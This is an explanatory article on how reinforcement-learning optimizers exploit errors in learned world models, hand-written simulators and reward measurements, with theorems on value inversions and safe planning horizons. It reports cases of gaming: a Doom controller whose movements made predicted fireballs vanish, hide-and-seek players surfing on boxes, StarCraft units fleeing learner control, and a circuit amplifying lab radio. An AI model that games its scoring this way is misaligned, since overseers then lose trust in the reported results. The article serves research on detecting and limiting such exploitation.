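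### One choice in four setups

In a small example, two routes lead to a destination. The feedback source scores the faulty route at 10, but that route is worth 0 in the target environment, say because a bridge has collapsed. The sound route scores 5 and is worth 5.

| Setup | Evidence about the faulty route | Return in the target environment |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a frozen model | None that changes the model: the prediction stays at 10 | 0 every time |
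| Planner with a refreshed model | One failed journey, after which the prediction drops to 0 | 0 once, then 5 |
| Model-free learner in a flawed simulator | A reward of 10 on every trial | 0 |
| Model-free learner in the target environment | A reward of 0 on every trial | 5, once it has learned |

Over ten journeys, the planner with the frozen model collects 0 and the planner with the refreshed model collects 45.

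The simulator learner is the only one of the four that gets worse with practice. Let p be its probability of taking the faulty route. A simple policy-gradient update, averaged over many trials and with a step size of 1, adds

p(1 − p) × (reward for the faulty route − reward for the sound route)

to the log-odds of taking the faulty route. Starting from p = 0.5, three updates in the simulator raise p to 0.93. The learner's average return in the simulator goes up from 7.5 to 9.65, while the return that the same policy would get in the target environment goes down from 2.5 to 0.35. Anyone who watched only the simulator would see steady progress.

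In the target environment, the difference in reward is −5 instead of +5. With the same learner and update rule, three updates lower p to 0.07 and raise the return from 2.5 to 4.65.

The outcome here depends on whether the optimizer ever receives the true value of the faulty route, not on the type of optimizer. One planner and one model-free learner end up at 0, and one of each ends up at 5.

This invented example can't show that real systems behave this way, and it favors the refreshed model because it has only one faulty route. If there were 20 faulty routes, all scored above 5, and the model learned only about the route just tried, the planner would fail 20 times before it took the sound one. It would fail fewer times if the model generalized from the first few failures.

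### What the two sides disagree about

Every number in the table is consistent with the view that exploitation is common to all optimizers. All four systems optimized their scores and differed only in what scored them. The planner with the refreshed model exploited its model on the first journey. The learner in the target environment took the sound route only because that route scored higher there.

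A change to the last setup makes the reply stronger. Suppose that a faulty sensor in the target environment records 10 whenever the learner takes the faulty route. The learner now has ample real experience, but that experience reinforces the faulty route just as the simulator did. Acting in the world corrects wrong predictions about what will happen, but not a wrong measurement of how good the result was. Ibarz and colleagues note that a learner can exploit the reward even when the reward function is itself learned during training, as new experience comes in.

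The sensor is also part of the setup, as defenders of the setup view would say, but the view becomes hard to test if everything except the optimizer counts as setup. The general view, that optimizers pursue what they are scored on, is similarly hard to test because it is close to a definition and doesn't by itself predict how often anything goes wrong. Its best evidence is that different optimizers found nearly the same exploit, but this fits both views because people choose the score as part of the setup.

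Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear that one side often means a tendency and the other means the resulting harm. An optimizer can have a tendency to move towards flattering errors and still do no damage, because the errors are small, out of reach or soon corrected. But some of the disagreement is about facts:

1. Does an error in a model or simulator always give an optimizer something to exploit? If it nearly always does, designers have much less room than the setup view assumes.
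2. Do the errors of learned models differ from the flaws of hand-written simulators in ways that affect exploitation?
3. Do search effort and the type of optimizer change how much exploitation occurs?
4. Does experience in the target environment correct the fault, or does the optimizer just move on to the next one?
5. Is the diagnosis right? Some of the failures that people blame on model exploitation may have other causes, in which case they are evidence for neither view.

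## Whether an inaccurate model can always be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when policies can vary continuously, almost any inaccurate model ranks some worse policy above a better one. Designers can therefore rarely remove every such reversal without making the model perfect. The paper also proves that the reversals can't be large if the model is accurate enough and the horizon is short enough.

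### Two models, opposite rankings

Take two transition models, meaning two versions of the probabilities T(s′ | s, a), for the same task, so that the states, actions, starting positions, rewards and discount factor are all the same. Let J(π) be a policy's return under one of them and Ĵ(π) its return under the other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the two models *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

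J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

They call this disagreement a *value inversion*.

In the hill example, the learned model reverses the ranking of two policies. Stopping at the summit returns 18 both on the real hill and in the model, while "always go right" returns 0 on the hill and 21 in the model.

A wrong model doesn't have to invert the ranking of any two policies. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that whether a model ranks two policies correctly depends on the difference between its errors on them. Suppose two policies have true returns of 10 and 8. A model that underestimates both by 3 predicts 7 and 5, which is the right order. A model that underestimates only the better policy by 3 predicts 7 and 8, which is the wrong order, even though its total error is smaller.

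### Why misranked pairs are hard to avoid

The main theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues has four conditions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions.
- The set of policies contains an *open subset*. This means that, starting from some policy in the set, one can change the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set.
- Neither model is *trivial*, meaning that neither gives every policy the same return.
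- The models are not *equivalent*, meaning that they don't put all the policies in the same order.

Under these conditions, the set always contains a value inversion.

The last condition doesn't quite assume the conclusion, because two models can also order policies differently when one rates two policies as equal and the other doesn't. The theorem rules out a model whose only mistakes are ties of this kind.

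The proof uses small changes to a policy. Let p and q be the probabilities of stepping right in two different states. Suppose that the real return rises at a rate of 3 as p increases and 1 as q increases, while in the model the rates are 1 and 3. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 then increases the real return by 0.02 and decreases the predicted return by 0.02, so the old and new policies form an inversion.

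The *gradient* of the return collects these rates and points in the direction of steepest increase. Wherever the two gradients point in different directions, some small step improves one return and worsens the other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the gradients instead point the same way at every policy in the open subset, the models rank all policies identically, which the fourth condition excludes. This step uses the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions are parallel throughout a small region, they are parallel everywhere.

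The open subset can therefore be tiny. The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also applies to the policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and to those that, in every state, take some action with probability at least 0.99. So a designer can't avoid inversions by considering only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

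By the same reasoning, inversions exist among policies very close to the one that collected the data. Keeping an optimizer near its data doesn't remove them, but it makes them smaller, because similar policies have similar returns.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards

The theorem builds on *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares a true reward function with a proxy in a fixed environment. The paper calls the two functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

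Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because it then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. This result depends on the robot choosing among finitely many sets of rooms. On the set of all stationary policies, they prove that any two reward functions are hackable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

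The proof for reward functions doesn't carry over to inaccurate transition models. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its discounted visit count. If only the reward function changes, the visit counts stay the same, so both returns are linear functions of the same counts. If the transition model changes, the counts change too, and the returns no longer have this shared linearity. The gradient argument doesn't need it, and gives the result about rewards as a special case.

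Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show how to rewrite any case of model exploitation as reward hacking. For an inverted pair, they keep the real transitions and define a new reward function whose value for each state and action is the number of visits under π′ minus the number under π.

For example, suppose that π spends 8 steps at the summit and 2 on the slope, while π′ spends 3 at the summit and 7 on the slope. The invented reward is −5 for each step at the summit and +5 for each step on the slope, so π has a return of −30 and π′ has a return of 20. This reward ranks π′ higher, as the wrong model did, but it reproduces the model's mistake for only this pair. It may rank other policies quite differently from the model, so the two kinds of exploitation are less alike than the translation might suggest.

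An error in the reward function can't always be translated into an error about transitions. Consider a task with two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. No error about transitions can change the order of these policies, because whatever the transitions are, the first receives 1 at every step, the second receives nothing, and the third ends up in between. But a reward function that rewarded the other actions instead would reverse the order.

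A mistaken reward can therefore mislead an optimizer in cases where no mistaken model could. The faulty sensor discussed earlier is a mistake of this kind.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, some non-trivial proxy ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition that the original proof missed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They find no matching guarantee for models. The three-policy task is a counterexample, because every model ranks its policies in the same order, so no model gives a different ranking without reversing a pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that any simple rule determines when a finite set is free of inversions.

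### How far ahead an inaccurate model is safe

The strict definition treats a reversal of 0.001 the same as a reversal of 10, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues define a weaker version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε.

To find out when this can happen, they need to know how much one policy's return can differ between two models. The *simulation lemma* gives a limit. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions over all pairs of a state and an action. In other words, it is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the original lemma limits the difference in return to

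γδ / (1 − γ)².

The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Like the bound from Levine and colleagues, this limit soon exceeds the highest possible return. With δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000, it allows a difference of 9,990, although the highest possible return is 1,000.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to how the standard proof adds up errors. It assumes that the model can misplace another δ of the probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 it has misplaced 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two predictions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is about 13% after 200 steps. This gives a new limit,

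B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For h = 1,000, this limit is 909, and it is provably the smallest that holds for every environment. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the predicted return can still be wrong by 49.7 out of a possible 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement requires training models towards a different objective, because better analysis of the same error won't provide it.

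The safe horizon follows from this limit. Suppose that π is better than π′ by more than ε in the target environment, and that π′ is better by more than ε in the model. The two margins add up to more than 2ε. But their sum also equals the amount by which the model underrates π plus the amount by which it overrates π′, and each of these is at most B. So such a pair can exist only if B is greater than ε. Setting B = ε and solving for h gives

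H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

Suppose a designer tolerates reversals of up to ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step. The formula for the safe horizon then simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. H is 2 steps when δ = 1 (the worst possible error), 11 steps when δ = 0.01, and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model error 100 times smaller.

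An example shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. An agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its starting state, and nothing after that. The safe action always keeps it there, and the risky action has a 0.01 probability of making it leave. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action returns 11 and always taking the risky one returns 10, while the model predicts the reverse. At a horizon of 100, the real returns are 100 and about 50.

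The definition of ε-exploitation misses some large losses because it counts a reversed ranking of two policies as an inversion only when the model predicts a large difference between their returns. Suppose two policies really return 5 and 0, but the model predicts 5 and 5.01. A planner that uses the model picks the second policy and loses 5, yet the pair doesn't count as an inversion for any ε above 0.01.

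Staying within the safe horizon also limits this kind of loss. It keeps B at or below ε, and Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2B. With δ = 0.01 and 11 steps, the loss is therefore at most 2.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Earlier work had found that planners with poor models do better if they don't look far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) varied the discount factor used for planning but always measured success with a discount factor of 0.99. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, and gave the planners models fitted to between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to an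 effective horizon of about three steps.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If the planner considers only immediate reward, the same policy is best whatever the transition model predicts, so errors in that model don't affect the planner's choice. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under at least one possible model. In problems of this size, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. This gives the planner more policies with which to fit the noise in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number grows gradually in random problems, so designers can control overfitting by adjusting the discount factor.

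A short horizon can also make a planner perform worse, since a planner that looks three steps ahead will ignore a large reward ten steps away. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the planner's loss includes both the loss from a short horizon, which shrinks as the planning horizon gets longer, and the loss from model error, which grows. The safe horizon formula leaves out the loss from a short horizon. It applies to a task whose rewards are discounted at γ, so lowering γ to satisfy it changes the task. For example, a guarantee about the first 11 steps doesn't help much if a robot has to walk for a minute.

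### From a misranked pair to a bad result

The theorem supports the view that exploitation is common to all optimizers, because it applies to any two transition models that meet its conditions, whether the policies come from a planner or a model-free learner. The two models could be a learned model and a simulator, or a simulator and the physical world. The restriction to finitely many states and actions excludes most robots, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the continuous case to later work, but it seems unlikely to be safer.

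However, the theorem proves only that a misranked pair of policies exists, not that a search will find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some misranked pairs involve policies that an optimizer is unlikely to reach. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even if its proxy reward would undervalue that. A model can also misrank thousands of mediocre policies and still rank the best one first.

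Experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues give some evidence of how often a flaw leads to harm. In these experiments, Pan and colleagues built flawed reward functions for nine settings and optimized them, and reward hacking occurred in five. Almost any flawed reward function is hackable in the formal sense, so the existence of a misranked pair doesn't explain why hacking didn't occur in the other four.

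Learned models often rank a short list of policies correctly. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a learned model ranked eight robot-control policies in the same order as a simulator did. In *RoboWorld* (2026), another model's ranking of eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.970 (1 is perfect agreement) with results on physical robots.

Other models did rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* predicted success rates of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% for three policies whose actual rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, so it ranked the best of the three last. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA when they generated video in only two sampling steps, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

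These tests probably understate the risk from optimization. They measured fixed policies, and the eight in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, so most pairs were easy to rank. An optimizer searches a much larger set and tends to select policies whose performance the model overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The theorem also leaves open how large the loss is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared four pairs of models on a task with three states and two actions. They used γ = 0.9, so the highest possible return was 10, and they considered only policies with one adjustable probability.

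| Relation between the two models | δ | Largest actual inversion | Largest inversion the safe-horizon theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives all policies the same return | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Both give the same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The pair with the largest δ had a much smaller inversion than the pair with δ = 0.64, which shows that δ can be a poor predictor of the damage. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found both exploitable pairs by searching through random models, so the table doesn't show how common inversions of either size are.

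One reason is that δ is a worst case. Suppose a model is perfect for 999 state-action pairs and completely wrong for one. Its average error is 0.001, and if the error were 0.001 everywhere, the safe horizon for ε = 1 would be about 33 steps. But δ is 1, so the safe horizon is 2 steps. The formula gives 2 steps whether the wrong prediction is about stepping off a cliff, where such caution makes sense, or about a locked room that no policy can enter, where it is unnecessary. The designer also usually can't measure δ, because it depends on states and actions that the data don't cover.

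Total variation distance also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a model divides a room into small squares and predicts with certainty that a robot will be in the square next to the correct one, the error is 1, the same as if it had predicted a square on the other side of the room. Many usable models of robots could therefore have a safe horizon of barely more than one step for small ε.

The safe horizon still gives some support to the view that the learning setup determines whether an inaccurate model can be exploited, since designers can collect more data or choose tasks with shorter horizons. They can also replace the worst-case error with the average error on the recorded data, though the bound then needs an extra term for leaving the data, as in Levine and colleagues' version. The bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement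 Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than about ten steps at a time.

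## Errors in learned models compared with flaws in hand-written simulators

The theorem about misranked policies applies to both learned models and hand-written simulators. But the two tend to be wrong in different places, and an optimizer can exploit only the errors that its search reaches. The documented cases suggest that this difference affects how people find and repair a flaw much more than whether an optimizer exploits it.

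The table sorts some exploits by optimizer and feedback source.

| | Learned model | Hand-written simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The two-room plan that ended on the wrong side of a wall | None among 12 recent cases of reward hacking |
| Model-free optimizer | A Doom player whose movements put out fireballs | Hide-and-seek players that surfed on boxes, and StarCraft armies that left the area where the learner controlled them |

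The Doom optimizer, an evolutionary algorithm, belongs in the bottom row because it improves a policy from the results of trials.

The blank in the top row doesn't show that planners are safe in hand-written simulators. The 12 cases come from Dharna and colleagues, and machine-learning researchers probably train policies in physics engines more often than they plan in them. In principle, a planner can exploit a simulator just because the simulator responds identically every time. Suppose a planner finds a sequence of 500 button presses that wins a simulated game only if every press registers. The plan always works in the simulator, but if a real controller misses one press in 100, all 500 will register in only about 0.7% of attempts.

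Roboticists have taken precautions against plans that depend on one exact model. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) cites a planning method that looks for movements that work in several versions of a physics model at once. Its plans worked on a physical humanoid robot without any practice on that robot. This is evidence of a remedy, but it doesn't document a planner exploiting a model's errors, so the comparison between learned and hand-written feedback sources has to rest mainly on model-free optimizers.

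### The Doom player that put out fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The scenario counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

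They began by recording 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die in the next frame. It also carried a memory from frame to frame, called its *hidden state*. The controller, which had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, chose actions from the compressed frame and the hidden state. The evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's numbers to increase survival time in the predicted game. They used the real game again only for testing.

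In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some predicted games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller sometimes moved in a way that made it disappear. Movement has neither effect in the real game. Evolution favored these movements because the network predicted no fireball after them, so the controller survived longer.

Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the model. The second network doesn't predict a single next frame. It gives probabilities to several possibilities, and the program samples one. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how often it samples the less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

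| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard at the time scored 820 ± 58. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers got almost perfect scores in the model but did no better than random play in the game.

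A common way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a 5% probability to a monster firing in some frame and 95% to nothing happening. The monster then fires in 5% of such frames at τ = 1, about 7% at τ = 1.15, about 0.3% at τ = 0.5, and about one in six trillion at τ = 0.1.

This matches what Ha and Schmidhuber saw at τ = 0.1, where the monsters never fired whatever the player did. Almost every policy therefore got a perfect score, and evolution couldn't select among them, so the top row of the table isn't really a case of exploitation. The controller failed in the real game because it had never had to dodge anything, not because the search had moved towards a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the controller's own movements produced the false prediction.

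Randomness therefore brings back rare events that the player needs to practise on, and it makes fragile tricks unreliable. Suppose a trick works only if ten predictions in a row come out a certain way. If each does so with probability 0.99, the trick works 90% of the time. If added noise lowers that probability to 0.8, the trick works only 11% of the time. Ordinary dodging doesn't depend on such an exact sequence, so noise harms it less and evolution is more likely to select it.

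Too much noise makes the predicted game too hard to learn from. At high temperatures, fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The controllers trained at temperatures of 1.15 and 1.30 did better in the real game than in the model, which suggests that the noisy model was harder.

Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing the temperature with the highest score there would have meant choosing τ = 0.1, which had the lowest score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they tested the controllers in the real game.

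### Players that found flaws in game engines

Dharna and colleagues recount how a team led by Bowen Baker trained players for hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The team rewarded one group of players for staying hidden and another for finding them, in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The arena had no edges at first, so the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Baker's team then added boundaries and a penalty for going outside them.

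After that, the players developed the kinds of strategy the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over walls. Then the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the program let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders also found a flaw, which let them force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. The ramp then left the arena, and the seekers couldn't use it.

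The flaw in the StarCraft case was in how two programs fitted together. The researchers had built a set of small battles on top of the commercial game StarCraft II, with a learner controlling each unit. In an account for the collection, Jakob Foerster recalls that rewards were going up and training seemed to be on track. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the learners controlled them. The game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over and fought the battle.

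The flaw was in the code that decided who controlled the units. The simulated combat worked correctly, and winning was what the researchers wanted. They fixed the flaw by changing what happened at the boundary. They could instead have subtracted reward whenever the built-in AI took over, and Dharna and colleagues note that the case would then have counted as a flaw in the reward. Whether a flaw is attributed to the simulator or the reward can therefore depend on which one people choose to fix.

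### A circuit that picked up the radio

An optimizer that works directly on hardware has no simulated physics to exploit, but it can still score well without doing what its designers intended. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to try to configure a real electronic circuit as an oscillator, which produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to see whether evolution could manage without them. Dharna and colleagues also describe this experiment.

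The score rewarded a strong signal, even if it was only noise, as well as the right frequency and a steady rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping around. The circuit was using the tracks on its board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers in the lab, rather than oscillating on its own.

The score was based on two-millisecond samples, only 50 cycles at the target frequency. A signal that stayed steady that long could score well even if it changed soon afterwards. A longer measurement would probably have caught this circuit, but might not have caught one that picked up a steadier broadcast. The circuit would also presumably have lost its signal in a room without computers.

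### Where the flaws lie

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute most failures of this kind to states far from the model's training data. Such states arise easily in their experiment because they trained the model on recordings of random play, which lasted about 210 steps on average and so contained little of what a good player would see later in a game.

The four-legged robot in Singh's audit is a similar case, because the recording of its walking contained no falls. When Singh gave the rebuilt models the true history leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The original developers' model missed all eight of the falls it was tested on. In addition, only 12.8% of the commanded walking speeds and directions used to train the policies were close to one of the 21 in the recording.

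A model with gaps like these can still do well on held-out recordings, because those recordings have the same gaps. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes that a model used as an environment should instead be required to be reliable in the states that the policy itself visits. However, nobody knows which states those are until training has started, and they change as the policy changes.

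Learned models can also make errors about things that are common in their training data. The Doom recordings regularly showed monsters throwing fireballs, but at low temperatures the model stopped generating the fireballs. It also couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room.

Flaws in hand-written simulators more often come from simplified physics or from how programs connect. Contact between objects is a common problem. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, moved a real robot arm, tracked it with 24 cameras to within a millimetre, and repeated the movements in three simulators. Several physics engines followed the simplest movement closely, but one became unstable, apparently because it treated parts of the arm as colliding with each other. Collins and colleagues conclude that the simulators modelled the arm's own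 movement accurately but that its interactions with objects remained an unsolved problem. They kept most settings at their defaults, so an expert might have got better results.

The simulators also advance in discrete time steps. Collins and colleagues used steps of 0.01 seconds in one simulator and 0.0001 seconds in another. An object moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in the longer step and half a millimetre in the shorter one. If an engine checks for collisions only at the end of each step, a small object could pass through a thin wall when the steps are long. A learner rewarded for reaching the other side could learn to make this happen.

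The contrast is only a tendency, because many hand-written simulators contain parameters fitted to data. The robotic fish's simulator, for example, used fluid coefficients fitted to moderate strokes. It was inaccurate for small, fast strokes for much the same reason that a learned model is inaccurate far from its data.

### What the optimizer can see

The Doom controller could read the network's hidden state, which helped determine what the network would predict next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which players don't normally have. With this access, the controller can learn which movements push the hidden state towards predictions without fireballs, even if nothing visible on the screen would reveal those movements.

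*World Models* didn't measure how much access to the model's hidden state contributed to the exploit, since every controller in its temperature table had that access. Removing it would also have had a drawback, because the hidden state contains useful predictions as well as possible openings for an exploit. In a separate car-racing task, the hidden state held predictions about the road, and the controller trained in the real environment. It scored 906 with the hidden state and 632 without it, or 788 without it but with a slightly larger controller.

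Hand-written simulators can also give a policy too much information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that this information may be complete and exact, while a robot's sensors are noisy, delayed or blocked. A policy that relies on it will do worse on the robot even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

Access to hidden information makes some exploits easier, but optimizers can find exploits without it. The accounts of box surfing and the StarCraft armies don't suggest that the learners read the engine's memory. They only had to try an action and receive more reward when it worked.

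### Whether the exploit keeps working, and who can repair it

Box surfing works every time in that version of the hide-and-seek game. The game was also the target environment, so the seekers' wins by surfing were real. The Doom player's trick worked in only some of the predicted games and had no counterpart in the real game. For a robot, both kinds of exploit would be useless outside the simulation, even if they worked reliably inside it.

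A learner also learns to exploit a flaw faster when the flaw is reliable, because a bug that increases reward on every trial gives a very clear signal. Adding randomness weakens that signal in both physics engines and learned models. Roboticists often use *domain randomization*, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator with different masses, friction or delays. A trick that depends on one exact value of friction will then fail in most versions. Raising the temperature in Doom had a similar purpose, but it varied individual predictions instead of fixed physical properties.

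A hand-written flaw is usually easier to repair once someone has noticed it, because a programmer can look for the line of code responsible. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary rule and the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the arena, and neither repair required new data. But the hide-and-seek players went on to find other flaws, so fixing one bug didn't make the engine safe to optimize against. An engine may also simplify contact deliberately because a more accurate calculation would be too slow, and the programmer can't remove that flaw without giving up some of the speed that made the simulator useful.

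When a learned model makes fireballs disappear, there is no single line of code to correct. The usual repair is to collect data where the model is wrong and retrain it, which can change its predictions elsewhere. Changing the network without new data may just replace one fault with another. Singh rebuilt the robot model with five separate prediction heads and trained it on the same recording. This time the model was too pessimistic, and predicted a fall by about step 17 of every imagined episode. Of the two policies trained in it, one fell in every test episode. The other avoided falls in the physics test by standing still, but did not walk.

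### Simulation optimization bias

Domain randomization lets researchers estimate part of the exploitation problem without a robot. Muratore and colleagues measure how much a policy's score benefits from tuning to the particular simulators used in training. They call this the *simulation optimization bias*.

Let ξ stand for a simulator's physical settings, such as mass and friction, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a policy. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's return in one simulator, and J(θ) is its average return over the whole distribution of possible settings. Training uses only n sampled simulators, so the optimizer sees the estimate

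Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

The bias is

b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ),

where each maximum is over θ. In words, it is how much higher the best score on a random sample of simulators is, on average, than the best score anyone could get across all of them. It can't be negative, because this is the optimizer's curse again, with sampled simulators as the source of error.

Suppose that friction is equally likely to be low or high. One policy scores 10 with low friction and 0 with high friction, a second does the reverse, and a cautious third policy scores 7 with either. The cautious policy is best overall, since the two specialists average 5. Training in a single simulator will pick a specialist with a score of 10, which is 3 more than the cautious policy's score, so the bias is 3. With two simulators, both have the same friction half the time, and training still picks a specialist. Otherwise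 it picks the cautious policy, so the average best score drops to 8.5 and the bias to 1.5. With three simulators, the bias is 0.75.

A designer can't calculate the bias directly, because it involves the best possible policy across all simulators. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate the *optimality gap*, which is how far a given policy falls short of that best policy. Their training procedure works like this:

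1. Sample some simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Sample several fresh sets of simulators. For each set, start from the candidate and train a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record the difference in return.
4. Resample these differences many times to get an upper confidence limit on their average.
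5. Stop if the limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

Extra training on fresh simulators will gain little if the candidate already copes with most conditions, but the reference policies will do much better on their own simulators if the candidate depends on the conditions it trained in. In the friction example, the low-friction specialist's true gap to the cautious policy is 2. Compared with reference policies trained on one fresh simulator each, it falls short by 0 half the time and by 10 the other half, so the estimated gap averages 5, which is the true gap of 2 plus a bias of 3. In general, the expected estimate is the true gap plus the bias, so the estimate overstates the gap on average.

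The estimate assumes that training finds the best policy for each sample, but model-free learning doesn't guarantee this. Some reference policies did worse than the candidate on their own simulators. In those cases, the procedure substitutes a better reference policy if it has one, and otherwise counts the difference as zero. The procedure also requires a lot of extra simulation. If it trains ten reference policies, each on as many simulators as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the simulated experience goes into the policy that people will use.

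Muratore and colleagues tested their policies on two real machines without further training. One machine tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. For comparison, they also tested policies trained with PPO, a common model-free algorithm, in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values. The PPO policies solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials on the real plate and in all 10 on the real cart. Policies from the new procedure transferred in most cases.

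So did policies from an older method, which also trained on randomized simulators but didn't estimate the bias. The results are therefore good evidence for randomization, but they don't show that the stopping rule added much or that the PPO policies failed through exploitation. The PPO policies coped with a narrower range of masses, friction and delays in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues suspect that the assumed friction was wrong for the ball task. A policy can fail for that reason even if training didn't steer it towards an error in the simulator.

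The method's main limitation is that it detects only differences between the sampled simulators. If every version of a hill simulator leaves out the cliff, policies that walk off the edge will do well in all of them, and the estimated gap can be close to zero. The real cart had a worn plastic gear that the simulators didn't represent, which Muratore and colleagues think is why all the policies had more trouble with the real cart. They acknowledge that their estimate assumes the target lies within the range of simulators, and that nobody can guarantee this for a physical machine.

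### Moving policies between physics engines

Testing a policy in a second physics engine can reveal flaws that randomizing the first one would miss. Collins and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved controllers for a small humanoid robot in one simulator, ran the successful ones in another, and discarded those that relied on unrealistic physics. The remaining controllers did better on the real robot, although the researchers had to correct an instability by hand.

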